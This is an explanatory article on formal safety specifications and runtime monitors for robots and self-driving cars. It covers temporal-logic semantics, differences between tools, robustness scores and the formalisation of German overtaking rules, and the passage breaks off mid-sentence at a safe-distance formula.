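# Formal safety specifications and provably correct monitors for robots and autonomous vehicles

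## What are a safety specification, its meaning and a monitor?

A safety specification is a statement of what a system must always or never do, written so that people or programs can check the system's behaviour against it. A runtime monitor is a program or circuit that does this checking, either while the system runs or afterwards from a recording. Researchers usually call the field runtime verification, after a workshop founded in 2001. *Introduction to Runtime Verification* (Bartocci, Falcone and colleagues) notes that other communities had worked on monitoring under other names long before then.

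Safety standards for robots that share space with people limit how close a robot may come to a person and how fast it may move nearby. Before deployment, a developer can argue that the robot will stay within those limits. In *Increasing Confidence in Autonomous Systems*, Fisher, Ferrando and Cardoso (2021) note that such assessments are only estimates, and they add monitors to check the limits in practice. A monitor's report is evidence of safety only if the specification has one known meaning and the monitor computes that meaning.

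### A rule for a warehouse robot

For example, a robot might carry goods through a warehouse at 1.5 metres per second, in aisles where people also work. Its sensors deliver a sample ten times a second. The engineers want the robot to come to a stop within half a second of a person coming within 1.5 metres. At full speed it travels 15 centimetres between samples and 75 centimetres in half a second, so if it meets the deadline, it stops at least 60 centimetres short of a stationary person in its path.

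As a formula, the rule is:

G(near → F[0,5] stopped)

G stands for "globally" and means that whatever follows it must hold at every sample. The word *near* means "a person is within 1.5 metres", and the arrow means "if … then". F stands for "future", and F[0,5] means "at some sample from now to five samples from now", which is a span of half a second at ten samples a second. The word *stopped* means "the robot's speed is at most 0.05 metres per second", because a real speed sensor rarely settles on exactly zero. The whole formula means that whenever a person is near, the robot must be stopped at that sample or at one of the next five.

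Logicians call *near* and *stopped* atomic propositions, which are yes-or-no facts that the formula does not break down any further. The formula contains no distances or speeds, so other software has to turn a distance reading into "near" or "not near". Tumova, Verhagen and Vahs (2026), in *Temporal logics and formal synthesis for robot planning and control*, call this step a labelling function because it labels each state of the robot with the propositions that are true there.

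The labelled samples, in time order, form a trace. *Formalizing MLTL Formula Progression in Isabelle/HOL* (Kosaian, Wang and colleagues, 2024) represents a trace as a list of sets, one per time step, each containing the propositions true at that step. For example, a robot that comes near a person and then stops might produce the trace [{}, {near}, {near}, {near, stopped}].

### What the formula means

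The syntax of a logic determines which strings of symbols are formulas. Its formal semantics defines mathematically, for every formula and every trace, whether the trace satisfies the formula. Bartocci and colleagues distinguish a property, which is a set of traces (all the acceptable ones, say), from a specification, which is a text that denotes such a set. Readers may disagree about which set an English specification denotes. A formal semantics fixes the set, though it may not be the one the engineers intended.

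Write π for a trace, and π, i ⊨ φ for "the formula φ holds at step i of π". The clauses that matter here are short:

- **Atomic proposition:** π, i ⊨ near exactly when *near* is in the set at step i.
- **Always:** π, i ⊨ G φ exactly when π, j ⊨ φ for every step j ≥ i.
- **Eventually within:** π, i ⊨ F[a,b] φ exactly when π, j ⊨ φ for at least one step j from i + a to i + b.
- **Until:** π, i ⊨ φ U ψ exactly when ψ holds at some step j ≥ i, and φ holds at every step from i up to, but not including, j.

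The warehouse rule has no "until" in it, but a neighbouring rule might: *stopped* U *clear*, meaning that the robot stays put until the aisle is clear, and that the aisle does at some point become clear. "Until" is also the operator from which Tumova and colleagues build the other two. F φ is shorthand for "true until φ", and G φ for "it is not the case that eventually not φ". (Logics differ in the fine print of their "until", which matters more than one might expect.)

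The arrow also needs a definition. "If A then B" fails only at a step where A is true and B is false, so the warehouse rule holds at every step when nobody is near, whatever the robot does.

Two example runs have eleven samples each. In both, the robot drives towards a person standing still, and the distance first drops below 1.5 metres at step 3, where the sensor reads 1.45 metres. The robot brakes hard in run A and a little more gently in run B.

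| Step | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *near* (both runs) | no | no | no | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| Speed in run A (m/s) | 1.5 | 1.5 | 1.5 | 1.5 | 1.13 | 0.75 | 0.38 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Speed in run B (m/s) | 1.5 | 1.5 | 1.5 | 1.5 | 1.25 | 1.0 | 0.75 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0 | 0 |

In run A, nobody is near at steps 0 to 2, so the "if … then" holds. Somebody is near at step 3, and the window runs from step 3 to step 8. The robot is stopped at step 7, within that window. The windows that open at steps 4, 5 and 6 also contain step 7, and from step 7 onwards the robot is already stopped when each window opens. The inner formula therefore holds at every step, so run A satisfies the rule.

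In run B the window for step 3 again ends at step 8, when the robot is still rolling at 0.25 metres per second, so the inner formula fails at step 3. It holds at all the other steps (the window for step 4 reaches step 9, where the robot is stopped), but "always" requires it to hold at every step, so run B violates the rule. The robot comes to rest about a metre from the person and nobody gets hurt. How much the violation matters depends on why the engineers chose the rule.

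### Four logics

Temporal logics are formal languages for statements about how facts change over time, and four of them recur in work on robot monitors.

Linear temporal logic (LTL) can express the order of events but not the amount of time between them. Tumova and colleagues list G(request ⇒ F response) among its standard patterns, which means that every request eventually gets a response. Without its time interval, the warehouse rule has the same form, G(near → F stopped). A robot that keeps moving for an hour and then stops would satisfy it.

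Metric temporal logic (MTL) puts a time interval on the operators, which is how the half-second gets into the rule.

Signal temporal logic (STL) replaces atomic propositions with conditions on real-valued signals. With d for the distance to the person in metres, v for the speed in metres per second, and time in seconds, the rule becomes G(d ≤ 1.5 → F[0,0.5] v ≤ 0.05). The formula now includes the labelling step, so anyone can read the thresholds.

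Because STL works on numbers, it can also return a number, called robustness, which measures the margin by which a signal satisfies or violates the formula. A single condition such as v ≤ 0.05 has a score of 0.05 − v. Negation flips the sign, "and" takes the smaller of two scores and "or" the larger, "always" takes the minimum over time and "eventually" the maximum. *RTAMT* (Yamaguchi, Hoxha and Ničković, 2025), a paper on the monitoring library of that name, shows two controllers that should keep a signal at or below 1.1. One scores +0.048, its closest approach to the limit, and the other scores −0.198, its largest overshoot. A positive score always means that the signal satisfies the formula, and a negative score always means that the signal violates it. *Feasibility Restoration under Conflicting STL Specifications with Pareto-Optimal Refinement* (2026) states this property as soundness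 and completeness with respect to the yes-or-no semantics. A score of exactly zero is inconclusive (*Privacy-Preserving Robust Monitoring of Dense-Time Temporal Logic*, 2026).

The size of the score is harder to interpret than its sign. At step 3 of run B, the lowest speed in the window is 0.25, so "eventually stopped" scores 0.05 − 0.25 = −0.20. The person is 5 centimetres inside the zone, so "not near" scores −0.05. The rule "if near, then eventually stopped" is equivalent to "not near, or eventually stopped", and "or" takes the larger score, so the step scores −0.05. Every other step has a positive score, so the whole run also gets −0.05. This looks like a narrow miss, but it measures only how far the person was inside the zone, not how badly the robot braked. Taking the larger score also compares metres with metres per second, which has no physical meaning. Yamaguchi and colleagues describe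 the same effect in an example with a request and a grant. The ordinary score there is −1, because lowering the request is the smallest change that would satisfy the specification. Their library offers a variant of STL that holds the inputs fixed and scores only the system's response, which gives the same behaviour −2.

Mission-time LTL (MLTL) is the most restricted of the four. Its traces are finite, its intervals are bounded, and it counts time in whole steps. Kosaian and colleagues report that the team building the vehicle management system for NASA's Lunar Gateway space station surveyed the available languages and chose MLTL for its requirements. They also report that NASA had earlier used it for fault diagnosis in the knee of Robonaut2, a humanoid robot on the International Space Station. Every temporal operator needs a bound, so for an eight-hour shift at ten samples a second, the outer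 "always" of the warehouse rule becomes G[0,287999]. A step has no fixed duration, so if someone upgrades the sensors to twenty samples a second without changing the formula, the robot has a quarter of a second to stop instead of half a second.

The warehouse rule with its step counts, F[0,5] and so on, is MLTL in all but the bound on G.

### What a monitor does

Bartocci and colleagues describe a monitored system as three parts: the system itself, the instrumentation that records its events and passes them on as a trace, and the monitor, which reads the trace and gives a verdict. They normally expect a definite verdict to be final. Until there is enough evidence for one, the monitor reports that the result is undecided.

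A monitor for the warehouse rule needs only one counter. When a sample shows the robot stopped, the monitor clears the counter. When a sample shows a person near and the robot moving, the monitor starts the counter at zero, unless it is already running. At each further sample without a stop, the monitor adds one, and it reports a violation if the counter reaches five. One counter is enough even though each "near" sample opens a new window, because the oldest window always closes first and a single stop satisfies all the open ones.

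In run B the counter starts at step 3 and reaches five at step 8. No monitor that relies on the trace alone could report the violation earlier, since a robot that is rolling at step 7 might still stop at step 8. Yamaguchi and colleagues deal with this delay by rewriting a formula about the next five steps as one about the last five. Here the rewritten formula is "if a person was near five steps ago, then the robot has been stopped at some point since", counting both ends of the interval, and the monitor can evaluate it at once from data already recorded. The answer still comes half a second after the person came near. Where that is too late, engineers use predictive monitors, which add a forecast of what the system will do next. Fisher and colleagues give the example of a drone whose monitor warns that the battery will not last the trip home.

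A monitor that works during the run, like this one, is an online monitor. An offline monitor reads a stored trace after the run has ended. It can run slowly, read the trace backwards and put no load on the robot's computer, but it finds a violation too late for anyone to act on it. An online monitor has to process an incomplete trace sample by sample, within the memory and time that the robot can spare. Memory can be an obstacle. Schwenger (2020), in *Monitoring Cyber-Physical Systems*, considers the rule that every request must be granted within a second, where requests may arrive at any moment. An exact monitor has to store the arrival time of each request, and nobody can say in advance how many will arrive in a second. His monitoring language, RTLola, rejects such rules and offers approximations that run in constant memory. The warehouse robot does not have this problem because its samples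 come at a fixed rate.

### Monitoring and proof before deployment

The main alternative to monitoring a robot is to prove, before it runs, that it cannot break the rule. In model checking, the best-known automatic method, a program checks whether every possible behaviour of a mathematical model of the system satisfies the specification. If a behaviour violates the specification, the program reports it as a counterexample. A monitor checks only the runs that actually happen, so its overall guarantees are weaker, as *Topological Run-time Monitoring for Complex Systems* (2019) notes. Even if the warehouse robot follows the rule for a thousand shifts, it may still break it on the next one.

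A monitor has the advantage of checking the real machine. Model checking verifies a model, whose builders have to make assumptions about floors, brakes and human behaviour. Fisher and colleagues therefore verify a model first, then deploy monitors that detect when one of its assumptions no longer holds.

Exhaustive proof is also infeasible for many robots. The number of states in a model grows combinatorially with the number of its parts, and the survey *Formal Methods in Robot Policy Learning and Verification* (2026) gives this growth as one reason runtime monitoring emerged. Trained components such as neural networks make the problem worse, because there may be no tractable description of their behaviour to use in a proof. *Formal Specification and Verification of Autonomous Robotic Systems* (Luckcuck, Farrell and colleagues, 2019) concludes that testing and simulation alone are insufficient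 to ensure that autonomous robots behave correctly.

The warehouse monitor needs no access to the robot's planner. Its counter works on *near* and *stopped*, so it works the same way whether the planner is a hundred lines of C or a network with a billion parameters. This is the idea behind what Yamaguchi and colleagues call runtime assurance, in which designers let an unverified component drive and a simple, trusted fallback takes over when a monitor raises an alarm. *Safe-ROS* (2025) describes such an architecture for robots, with a formally verified safety layer around components that may be probabilistic or unverified. It also acknowledges that a complete safety argument needs more than the verification, and that the validity of the sensor data is an open question. In the warehouse, *near* is only as reliable as the software that detects people, which may itself be a trained network.

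The formula and the monitor can each be wrong in ways that are easy to miss. Suppose a robot stops for one sample in every six and creeps towards a person in between. It satisfies G(near → F[0,5] stopped) at every step, because any six consecutive samples include a stop, but an engineer who asked for a standstill wanted the robot to stay stopped. The monitor can also be wrong when the formula is right. If a programmer lets the counter run to six instead of five, the monitor accepts run B, which the formula's semantics rejects. Checking a monitored robot therefore means checking both that the formula expresses what the engineers intended and that the monitor correctly implements the formula.

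## How can one formula have several meanings?

Temporal logics use the same symbols but sometimes define them differently, and papers and tools do not always state which definition they use. The definitions differ in small details, such as which steps "until" covers or what counts as true after a recording has stopped. Most traces give the same result under either definition, but for each difference there is a short trace that satisfies a formula under one published definition and violates it under another.

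### Which steps a bounded "until" covers

Suppose the robot must stay stopped until the aisle is clear, and the aisle must become clear between three and five steps from now. The formula for this is *stopped* U[3,5] *clear*. In the trace below, the robot is still moving at the start.

| Step | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *stopped* | no | no | no | yes | yes |
| *clear* | no | no | no | no | yes |

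All the definitions require *clear* to hold at some step from 3 to 5, and here it holds at step 4. They differ on when *stopped* must hold before then. In MLTL, it must hold only at the steps inside the interval before the aisle is clear. Step 3 is the only such step here, so the trace satisfies the formula. Kosaian and colleagues note in a footnote that "until" is different in MTL over the natural numbers, where the left side (here *stopped*) must hold at every earlier step, including those before the interval starts. The robot was moving at steps 0, 1 and 2, so the trace violates the formula under MTL.

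An engineer who wrote the formula to keep the robot out of an occupied aisle would not want MLTL's answer. The problem is worse if the aisle is already clear at step 3, because no step of the interval comes before step 3. The condition on *stopped* then applies to no steps, so a robot that never stops satisfies the formula. Aurandt, Jones and Rozier use this fact in *Towards a Safe, Verified Runtime Monitor for Embedded Systems* to get earlier verdicts from R2U2, an MLTL monitor that the Lunar Gateway team also runs.

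Either logic can express both requirements. In MLTL, G[0,2] *stopped* ∧ (*stopped* U[3,5] *clear*) requires a standstill from the start. In MTL, F[3,3] (*stopped* U[0,2] *clear*) moves the "until" three steps into the future, so it doesn't constrain steps 0 to 2. The two logics give "until" the same meaning when its lower bound is zero.

The risk comes when someone copies a formula from one tool to another. In their STL library RTAMT, Yamaguchi and colleagues define "until" so that the left side must hold from the present moment on, as in MTL. Kenwright, Roop and colleagues (2026) use the same definition in *Synchronous Observers Revisited for Runtime Verification of Lustre Using STL*, where they generate monitors in Lustre, a programming language for control software. Copying an "until" from either of them into an MLTL monitor weakens the requirement, or strengthens it if the "until" is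 under a negation. Kosaian and colleagues describe MLTL as a widely used subset of STL and MTL, which may make the copying look safer than it is.

"Since", the past-time counterpart of "until", has the same problem. For example, *stopped* S[3,5] *near* at step 10 is meant to say that a person was near three to five steps ago, between steps 5 and 7, and that the robot has been stopped since. If the person was near only at step 5, and the robot stood still from step 5 to step 7 and then drove off, the two logics disagree. Past-time MTL requires *stopped* to hold through step 10, so the formula is false. Past-time MLTL requires it only through step 7, so the formula is true even though the robot has been driving for three steps.

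Aurandt and colleagues describe this difference because R2U2 changed the logic it uses for past-time formulas. Earlier versions used MLTL for the future and past-time MTL for the past. The new version, which they rewrote in the language Rust, uses past-time MLTL, partly for consistency and partly to save memory. A team that upgrades can therefore get a different verdict from an unchanged "since" formula.

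Time bounds also break rules of logic that engineers may know from LTL. There, "not (φ until ψ)" is equivalent to "ψ never holds, or ψ stays false until a step where φ is false as well". Amara, Foughali and colleagues (2026), in *On the monitorability of linear-time timed logics*, correct an earlier paper of their own that used this rule with time bounds attached. Their counterexample carries over to the warehouse. Take *stopped* U[1,2] *clear*, with a robot that moves at step 0 and then stands still in a clear aisle at step 1. In MTL the formula is false, because the robot moved at step 0. Its supposed negation is false too:

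- The aisle is clear at step 1, so "*clear* never holds in the interval" fails.
- The other half needs a step in the interval where the aisle is not clear and the robot is moving, with the aisle not clear at any step before it. Step 1 does not qualify, and it rules out step 2.

A formula and its negation cannot both be false, so the rule must be wrong. The robot's movement at step 0 is what makes the original formula false, and step 0 lies before the interval, where the rewritten formula cannot pick it up. In MLTL the left side matters only inside the interval, and there the rule survives. (Slips of this sort are not confined to one group. Kosaian and colleagues report that the original semantics of Metric Interval Temporal Logic, a relative of MTL, turned out to be incorrectly specified.)

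### Whether the present moment counts

Amara and colleagues use the strict "until", which skips the present moment and starts with the next entry in the trace. In one of their examples, the formula is *b* U[2,5] *c*, and the trace has *a* at time 3, *b* at time 4 and *c* at time 7. The *c* comes four time units after the first event, which is within the interval, and the only event in between is a *b*, so the strict "until" accepts the trace. The ordinary, non-strict "until" also requires a *b* at the first event, which is an *a*, so it rejects the trace.

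The choice between a strict and a non-strict reading also affects "eventually" and "always", since both are shorthand for formulas with "until". Suppose a person comes near at a sample where the robot is standing still, and the robot then drives for the next five samples. Under the non-strict reading of F[0,5] *stopped*, the warehouse rule holds at that sample because the robot is already stopped. Under the strict reading, only later samples count, so the robot has broken the rule. A strict "always" at the front of the rule would also skip the first sample of every recording.

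Theorists like the strict version because it can express more. For example, "at the next step, φ" can be written as "false until φ". Since "false" can't hold at any step in between, φ must hold at the next step. *Towards Bridging the Gap between High-Level Reasoning and Execution on Robots* (2024) notes that the strict operator can express the non-strict one but not vice versa.

Yamaguchi and colleagues print the same definition of "next", but their "until" is non-strict. Taken literally, their "next φ" means "φ now", because "false" would have to hold at the present step if φ came any later. Their "previous" has the same flaw, so their operator for a rising signal, "previously not φ, and now φ", could never be true. The error is in the printed definitions and need not affect the library's code, but anyone who built a second monitor from the paper would reproduce it.

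### When the recording ends

A log is finite, so a formula about the future can refer to steps after it ends. Suppose a robot stands still for a whole log of ten steps, numbered 0 to 9, and someone evaluates G[3,5] *stopped* and F[3,5] *stopped* at step 8. The interval covers steps 11 to 13, which are not in the log. When a log ends before the interval begins, MLTL defines "always" (G) as true and "eventually" (F) as false. The first formula is therefore true and the second false, although a robot that is always stopped during an interval would ordinarily also be stopped at some step in it.

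If the log covers only part of the interval, the outcome depends on how an atomic proposition is evaluated after the log ends. Kosaian and colleagues define an atomic proposition as false on an empty trace, which is all that remains after the last step. At step 5, the interval covers steps 8 to 10. The robot is stopped at steps 8 and 9, but *stopped* counts as false at step 10, after the log ends, so the "always" is false. The table shows G[3,5] *stopped* through the end of the log.

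| Formula evaluated at step | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Interval | 7–9 | 8–10 | 9–11 | 10–12 | 11–13 |
| MLTL | true | false | false | true | true |
| STL as defined for RTAMT | true | true | true | true | true |
| Strong reading | true | false | false | false | false |
| Weak reading | true | true | true | true | true |

MLTL's verdict changes from true to false and back, even though the robot stands still throughout. The verdict also depends on whether the engineers use *stopped* or *moving* as the atomic proposition. With *moving*, they would write G[3,5] ¬*moving*. Because *moving* is false past the end of the log, ¬*moving* is true there, and the formula is true at steps 5 and 6 as well. RTAMT's definition avoids the problem by shortening the interval to the part that the signal covers.

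Under a strong reading, a requirement counts as met only if the recorded part is enough to establish it, while under a weak reading it counts as met unless the recorded part refutes it. At step 8, G[3,5] *stopped* and F[3,5] *stopped* are both false under the strong reading and both true under the weak one. Each reading is easier to explain than MLTL's mixture, but each has a drawback. Under the strong reading, "always φ" is no longer equivalent to "not eventually not φ" past the end of the log, unless every negation also switches the reading from strong to weak. MLTL keeps this equivalence with ordinary negation, as Kosaian and colleagues proved in Isabelle.

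For the warehouse rule, the convention can decide whether a good run counts as a violation. In run A, the robot stops in time, at step 7. If the log breaks off after step 6, it ends with the person near and the robot still rolling at 0.38 metres per second, so it contains no stop. The rule is false on that log under MLTL's definition and the strong reading, but true under the weak reading. Aurandt and colleagues avoid this problem by assuming that the trace will always continue, which suits a monitor on a running robot but not an investigator with a broken-off log. Kenwright and colleagues add a third verdict, "unknown", for windows still open.

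### Samples and continuous time

MTL has two standard semantics. Under the pointwise semantics, a trace is a sequence of timestamped entries, and a formula is true or false only at those entries. Under the continuous semantics, a trace is a signal, which *Expressive Completeness of Metric Temporal Logic* (2012) defines as a function from the real numbers to sets of atomic propositions, and a formula is true or false at every instant. *Integrated Modeling and Verification of Real-Time Systems through Multiple Paradigms* (2009) defines MTL with the time domain as a parameter, so the same formula has one meaning over whole numbers and another over the reals.

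Interpreting the rule in continuous time and over samples can give different results in the warehouse example. The robot approaches at 1.5 metres per second and is 1.60 metres from the person at step 2 and 1.45 metres away at step 3. It crosses the 1.5-metre line between those samples, about 0.27 seconds into the run, so in continuous time the half-second expires at about 0.77 seconds. Over samples, the half-second starts at step 3 and expires at step 8, 0.8 seconds into the run. A robot that stops at 0.78 seconds therefore satisfies the rule over samples but violates it in continuous time.

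A person can also be near only between two samples. *Near* is then false at every sample, so the rule holds over samples even if the robot drives straight on, whereas in continuous time the robot must stop within half a second. How much this matters depends on the speeds. If the person, like the robot, moves at up to 1.5 metres per second, they approach each other at no more than 3 metres per second. A person who spends less than a tenth of a second inside the zone gets less than a centimetre past its edge if they pass in a straight line, but could get almost 15 centimetres inside if they step in and straight back out.

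A formula is sometimes easier to satisfy in continuous time than in sampled time. If the robot stops only for an instant between two samples, "eventually stopped" is true in continuous time but false in sampled time.

The pointwise semantics gives stranger results for logs that record only changes. Suppose such a log has three entries: the robot is moving at 0 seconds, stopped at 1 second, and still stopped at 5 seconds, when the aisle becomes clear. With bounds in seconds, F[2,3] *stopped* is false at the first entry because no entry falls between 2 and 3 seconds, even though the robot was standing still throughout that second.

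RTAMT supports both discrete and dense time, and the programmer chooses between them by creating the monitor from a class with either "DiscreteTime" or "DenseTime" in its name. The discrete version evaluates formulas only at samples, while the dense version assumes that each value persists until the next sample. With samples at a fixed rate, this assumption makes the two versions agree about the warehouse rule, but neither can detect the crossing at 0.27 seconds. In RTAMT's interface to the Robot Operating System, a software framework that many robots use, an engineer can keep the formula in a text file and give the sampling period on the command line that starts the monitor, in which case an archive of the file alone won't include the sampling period.

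To draw a conclusion about the real motion from samples, engineers need some margin. Yamaguchi and colleagues justify discrete evaluation with earlier work in which a strengthened or weakened specification carries results between discrete and continuous time. For the warehouse rule the strengthening is short enough to do by hand. Every instant lies within 0.05 seconds of a sample, and at 3 metres per second the distance changes by at most 15 centimetres in that time. If a person is ever within 1.5 metres, the nearest sample therefore shows at most 1.65 metres. The stop has to fall after that instant and within half a second of it, which samples one to four after the nearest sample always do. So if a run satisfies

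G(d ≤ 1.65 → F[1,4] *stopped*)

over its samples, the robot kept the original rule in continuous time, at least between the first sample and the last few.

However, some good runs fail the stricter rule. In run A, the distance at step 2 is 1.60 metres, so the stricter rule requires a stop between steps 3 and 6. The robot stops at step 7, so run A breaks the stricter rule even though it satisfies the original rule in continuous time.

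Kenwright and colleagues count time in whole ticks and say that sampled and continuous STL agree "under certain robustness conditions". They are unusually open that the relationship between the real signal and its samples is outside the scope of their paper, so readers know that this step of the argument is still missing.

### Rules that nothing tested, and scores of zero

A warehouse robot that works all night with nobody near it satisfies the rule even if its brakes have failed, because the rule applies only when someone is near. Logicians call this vacuous satisfaction, and only some tools report it to the user.

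An ordinary robustness score can hide the fact that a rule was never tested. Suppose nobody comes closer than 1.9 metres during the night and the robot never slows down. The rule's score is then 1.9 − 1.5 = 0.4. This is higher than the score for Run A, in which the robot does stop for someone. Run A scores 0.05 because the lowest possible speed is only 0.05 below the threshold for *stopped*.

Yamaguchi and colleagues deal with this in the variant of STL that separates a system's inputs from its outputs. In one of their examples, a request must lead to a grant, but no request comes. The ordinary score is +1, the distance by which the request signal missed its threshold. The score for the outputs alone is +∞ because no change in the outputs could break the rule, so a user who sees an infinite score knows that the run did not test the rule. A second measure, input vacuity, is how much the inputs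 could change before the condition arose. It is +1 here, and zero for a run that did test the rule. In the warehouse, the distance to the person would be the input and the robot's speed the output, so the output score for the empty night would be +∞.

A score of exactly zero is inconclusive, and it can easily occur in practice. For example, a range finder that reports whole centimetres will sometimes report exactly 1.50 metres. The condition d ≤ 1.5 is then true and the condition d < 1.5 is false, but both have a score of zero. RTAMT's formal definition contains only "greater than" conditions, while the examples in the same paper use "greater than or equal to". Where the definition converts the score of a fixed input to plus or minus infinity, it converts zero to minus infinity, which means "false". This is correct for "greater than", but a programmer who applied the same rule directly to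 "request ≥ 3" would treat a request of exactly 3 as no request, and the monitor would then skip the check on the grant.

### Where tools have disagreed

The best public record of such problems comes from ARCH-COMP, a yearly competition for tools that verify systems with both software and physical parts. In its falsification category, each tool searches for inputs that make a simulated system violate a requirement in MTL or STL. For years the organisers collected only the success rates. In 2021 they also collected the inputs and checked them independently. Ernst, Arcaini and colleagues (2021) report in *ARCH-COMP 2021 Category Report* that the check uncovered "configuration errors and computational discrepancies". These terms can include problems other than differences in semantics, so the check does not measure how often semantics alone was the cause.

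FalCAuN, one of the competition's entrants, evaluates STL over discrete time, and Ernst and colleagues warn that a violation it finds may not be a violation in continuous time. Its sampling intervals in the competition ranged from 1 to 10 time units. One requirement for an engine's fuel control defines a sudden throttle change as a jump within 0.05 time units, so FalCAuN could capture one only with samples at most 0.05 time units apart.

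The requirements for an automatic gearbox use "next", which has no meaning in continuous time because no instant comes directly after another. The organisers replaced it with "at some point between 0.001 and 0.1 seconds from now". At ten samples a second, this refers only to the next sample. According to *ARCH-COMP 2026 Category Report* (Khandait, Arcaini and colleagues, 2026), the 2026 competition prescribes a sample every 0.01 seconds, so the same wording covers any of the next ten samples.

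The result there can also depend on when the recording ends. The fuel-control requirement says that after any sudden change of throttle between 11 and 50 seconds, the fuel mixture must stay within limits from one to five seconds later. A change at 48 seconds therefore opens a window from 49 to 53 seconds, but the 2026 rules set a minimum simulation time of 51 seconds. If the simulation stops at 51 seconds and the mixture has stayed within limits until then, a tool that treats missing values as false reports a violation, while a tool that ignores them does not. Simulating for longer, which the rules allow, would remove the difference.

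Another benchmark simulates five cars in a line for 100 seconds. In 2021, one of its requirements nested three time windows of up to 65, 30 and 20 seconds, so it extended to 115 seconds, past the end of the simulation. All the other requirements for the cars ended by 100 seconds. In the 2026 rules, the innermost window is 5 seconds long, so the requirement ends at exactly 100 seconds.

Some verdicts are also so close that small numerical differences could reverse them. *Results on the Falsification Benchmarks* (2018), an earlier report from the same competition, includes a fuel-control violation with a score of −0.0000612. A slightly different way of filling in the signal between samples might have turned this violation into a pass. Khandait and colleagues report that the organisers still re-check every submitted violation centrally, so all the tools' results at least go through the same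 check.

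## How does a rule written in ordinary language become a precise one?

The warehouse engineers could choose their own thresholds for *near* and *stopped*. Developers of self-driving cars have less freedom, because they start from rules that legislators wrote for human drivers and courts. The German road traffic code, the Straßenverkehrs-Ordnung (StVO), forbids overtaking drivers from endangering the traffic behind them, but it doesn't specify a distance.

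In 2017 a group of engineers, logicians and lawyers in Munich and Würzburg turned part of the code's paragraph on overtaking, § 5(4), into a rule that a program can check on motorways. *Formalising and Monitoring Traffic Rules for Autonomous Vehicles in Isabelle/HOL*, by Rizaldi, Keinholz and colleagues, divides the work into two steps. Codification translates the sentences into LTL and treats each difficult word as an atomic proposition, to be defined later. Concretisation then defines each proposition in terms of positions, speeds and accelerations.

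### Codification

They take three requirements from the paragraph. A driver who moves to the left lane to overtake must not endanger anyone following in that lane. The driver must return to the right lane "as soon as possible" and must not obstruct the overtaken vehicle.

Four moments mark the manoeuvre. The car first touches the line between the lanes at t1 and is entirely in the left lane at t2. It touches the line again on its way back at t3 and is entirely in its original lane at t4. The formulas use five propositions.

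| Proposition | When it is true |
|---|---|
| *begin-overtaking* | from t1 until just before t2 |
| *merging* | at t3 |
| *finish-overtaking* | from t3 until just before t4 |
| *sd-rear* | while the car leaves a safe distance to the vehicles behind it |
| *safe-to-return* | while the car is far enough ahead of the vehicle it has passed |

The three requirements then become:

- **Do not endanger:** Φ1 = G(*begin-overtaking* → *sd-rear*)
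- **Return as soon as possible:** Φ2 = G(*merging* ↔ *safe-to-return*)
- **Do not obstruct:** Φ3 = G(*finish-overtaking* → *sd-rear*)

The double arrow means that both sides are true or both are false. The group takes "as soon as possible" to mean the moment when the gap to the passed vehicle becomes large enough, so the car must merge when and only when it is safe.

"Endangered" and "obstructed" are different words in the law, but both become *sd-rear*. The lawyers' reasoning was that German courts let an overtaking driver make the car behind slow down if that car can do so safely and without a collision. Legal commentaries also consider a distance safe if the vehicle behind could still stop if the one in front braked in an emergency.

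In his doctoral thesis, *Formal specification, monitoring, and verification of autonomous vehicles in Isabelle/HOL*, Rizaldi (2019) concedes that "endangered" can be read in other ways. The Vienna Convention on Road Traffic, the treaty behind many national codes, also tells drivers not to raise dust or smoke, and the UK Highway Code warns that litter thrown from a car could endanger motorcyclists. He leaves such things out because a motion planner has data only on positions, speeds and orientations, so the available data determined what "endangered" could mean.

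The same paragraph also requires drivers to leave enough room at the side of other road users, but none of the three formulas covers this. The 2017 paper omits that sentence from its quotation. Rizaldi quotes it and reports that the lawyers put the clearance at one metre, but he doesn't define a proposition or write a formula for it. A car could therefore satisfy all three formulas while passing a motorcyclist at a distance of 20 centimetres.

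### Concretisation: what counts as overtaking

To find t1 to t4 in a recording, a program has to determine which lane the car is in. Rizaldi and colleagues describe each lane as a strip between two boundaries made of straight segments, and the car as a rectangle. The car is inside a lane if all four corners are inside and none of the four edges crosses a boundary. For each corner, the program picks the boundary segments directly to its left and right and computes which side of each segment the corner is on. The result for each sample is a lane number, a list of the boundaries the car touches, or "outside".

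The overtaking detector then goes through the samples in order. For a car that starts in lane 0, it checks for consecutive runs of samples in lane 0, on the dividing line, in lane 1, on the line again, and back in lane 0. The first samples of the last four runs give t1, t2, t3 and t4. In the thesis's definition, any sample that doesn't fit this pattern ends the search with no result.

This definition does not refer to other vehicles. In 2015, Rizaldi and Althoff's *Formalising Traffic Rules for Accountability of Autonomous Vehicles* required another vehicle to be in front of the car at the start and behind it at the end. The two definitions disagree about a driver who pulls out from behind a lorry, changes their mind and drops back behind it. The 2017 detector reports a complete overtaking, although the manoeuvre does not meet the 2015 definition.

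### Concretisation: how much distance is safe

Both *sd-rear* and *safe-to-return* depend on the same calculation of a safe distance between two vehicles, one driving behind the other. The front vehicle brakes as hard as it can. The rear one keeps its speed for a reaction time δ and then also brakes as hard as it can. The distance is safe if the vehicles never touch.

Write v for speed and b for the strongest braking, with the subscripts r for the rear vehicle and f for the front one. The rear vehicle covers v_r·δ while its driver reacts and v_r²/(2b_r) while it brakes. The front vehicle covers v_f²/(2b_f). For the rear vehicle to stop short of the front one, the initial gap d must satisfy:

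d > v_r·δ + v_r²/(2b_r) − v_f²/(2b_f)

In the group's test run, a car pulls out to overtake at 16.7 metres per second (60 km/h). Another car follows in the left lane at the same speed, about 20 metres behind. Each can brake at 8 metres per second squared, and the reaction time is one second. Because the speeds and braking rates are equal, the two braking distances cancel, and the required gap is the distance covered in the reaction time, 16.7 metres. The actual gap is larger, so Φ1 holds.

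Comparing where the vehicles would stop does not always show whether they will collide. Suppose a car at 20 metres per second is 10 metres behind a lorry at 12 metres per second, and the lorry brakes at only 2 metres per second squared. The car needs 45 metres to stop. The lorry stops after 36 metres, which is 46 metres from where the car started, so the car would stop one metre short of it. But after the first second the car is still travelling at 20 metres per second and has covered 20 metres, while the lorry has covered 11. The gap is now one metre and the car is 10 metres per second faster, so it hits the lorry about a tenth of a second later.

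The group therefore uses a stricter condition when the front vehicle has the weaker brakes and two further things hold: it is the slower one when the rear vehicle starts to brake, and it would come to rest later. The gap must then satisfy:

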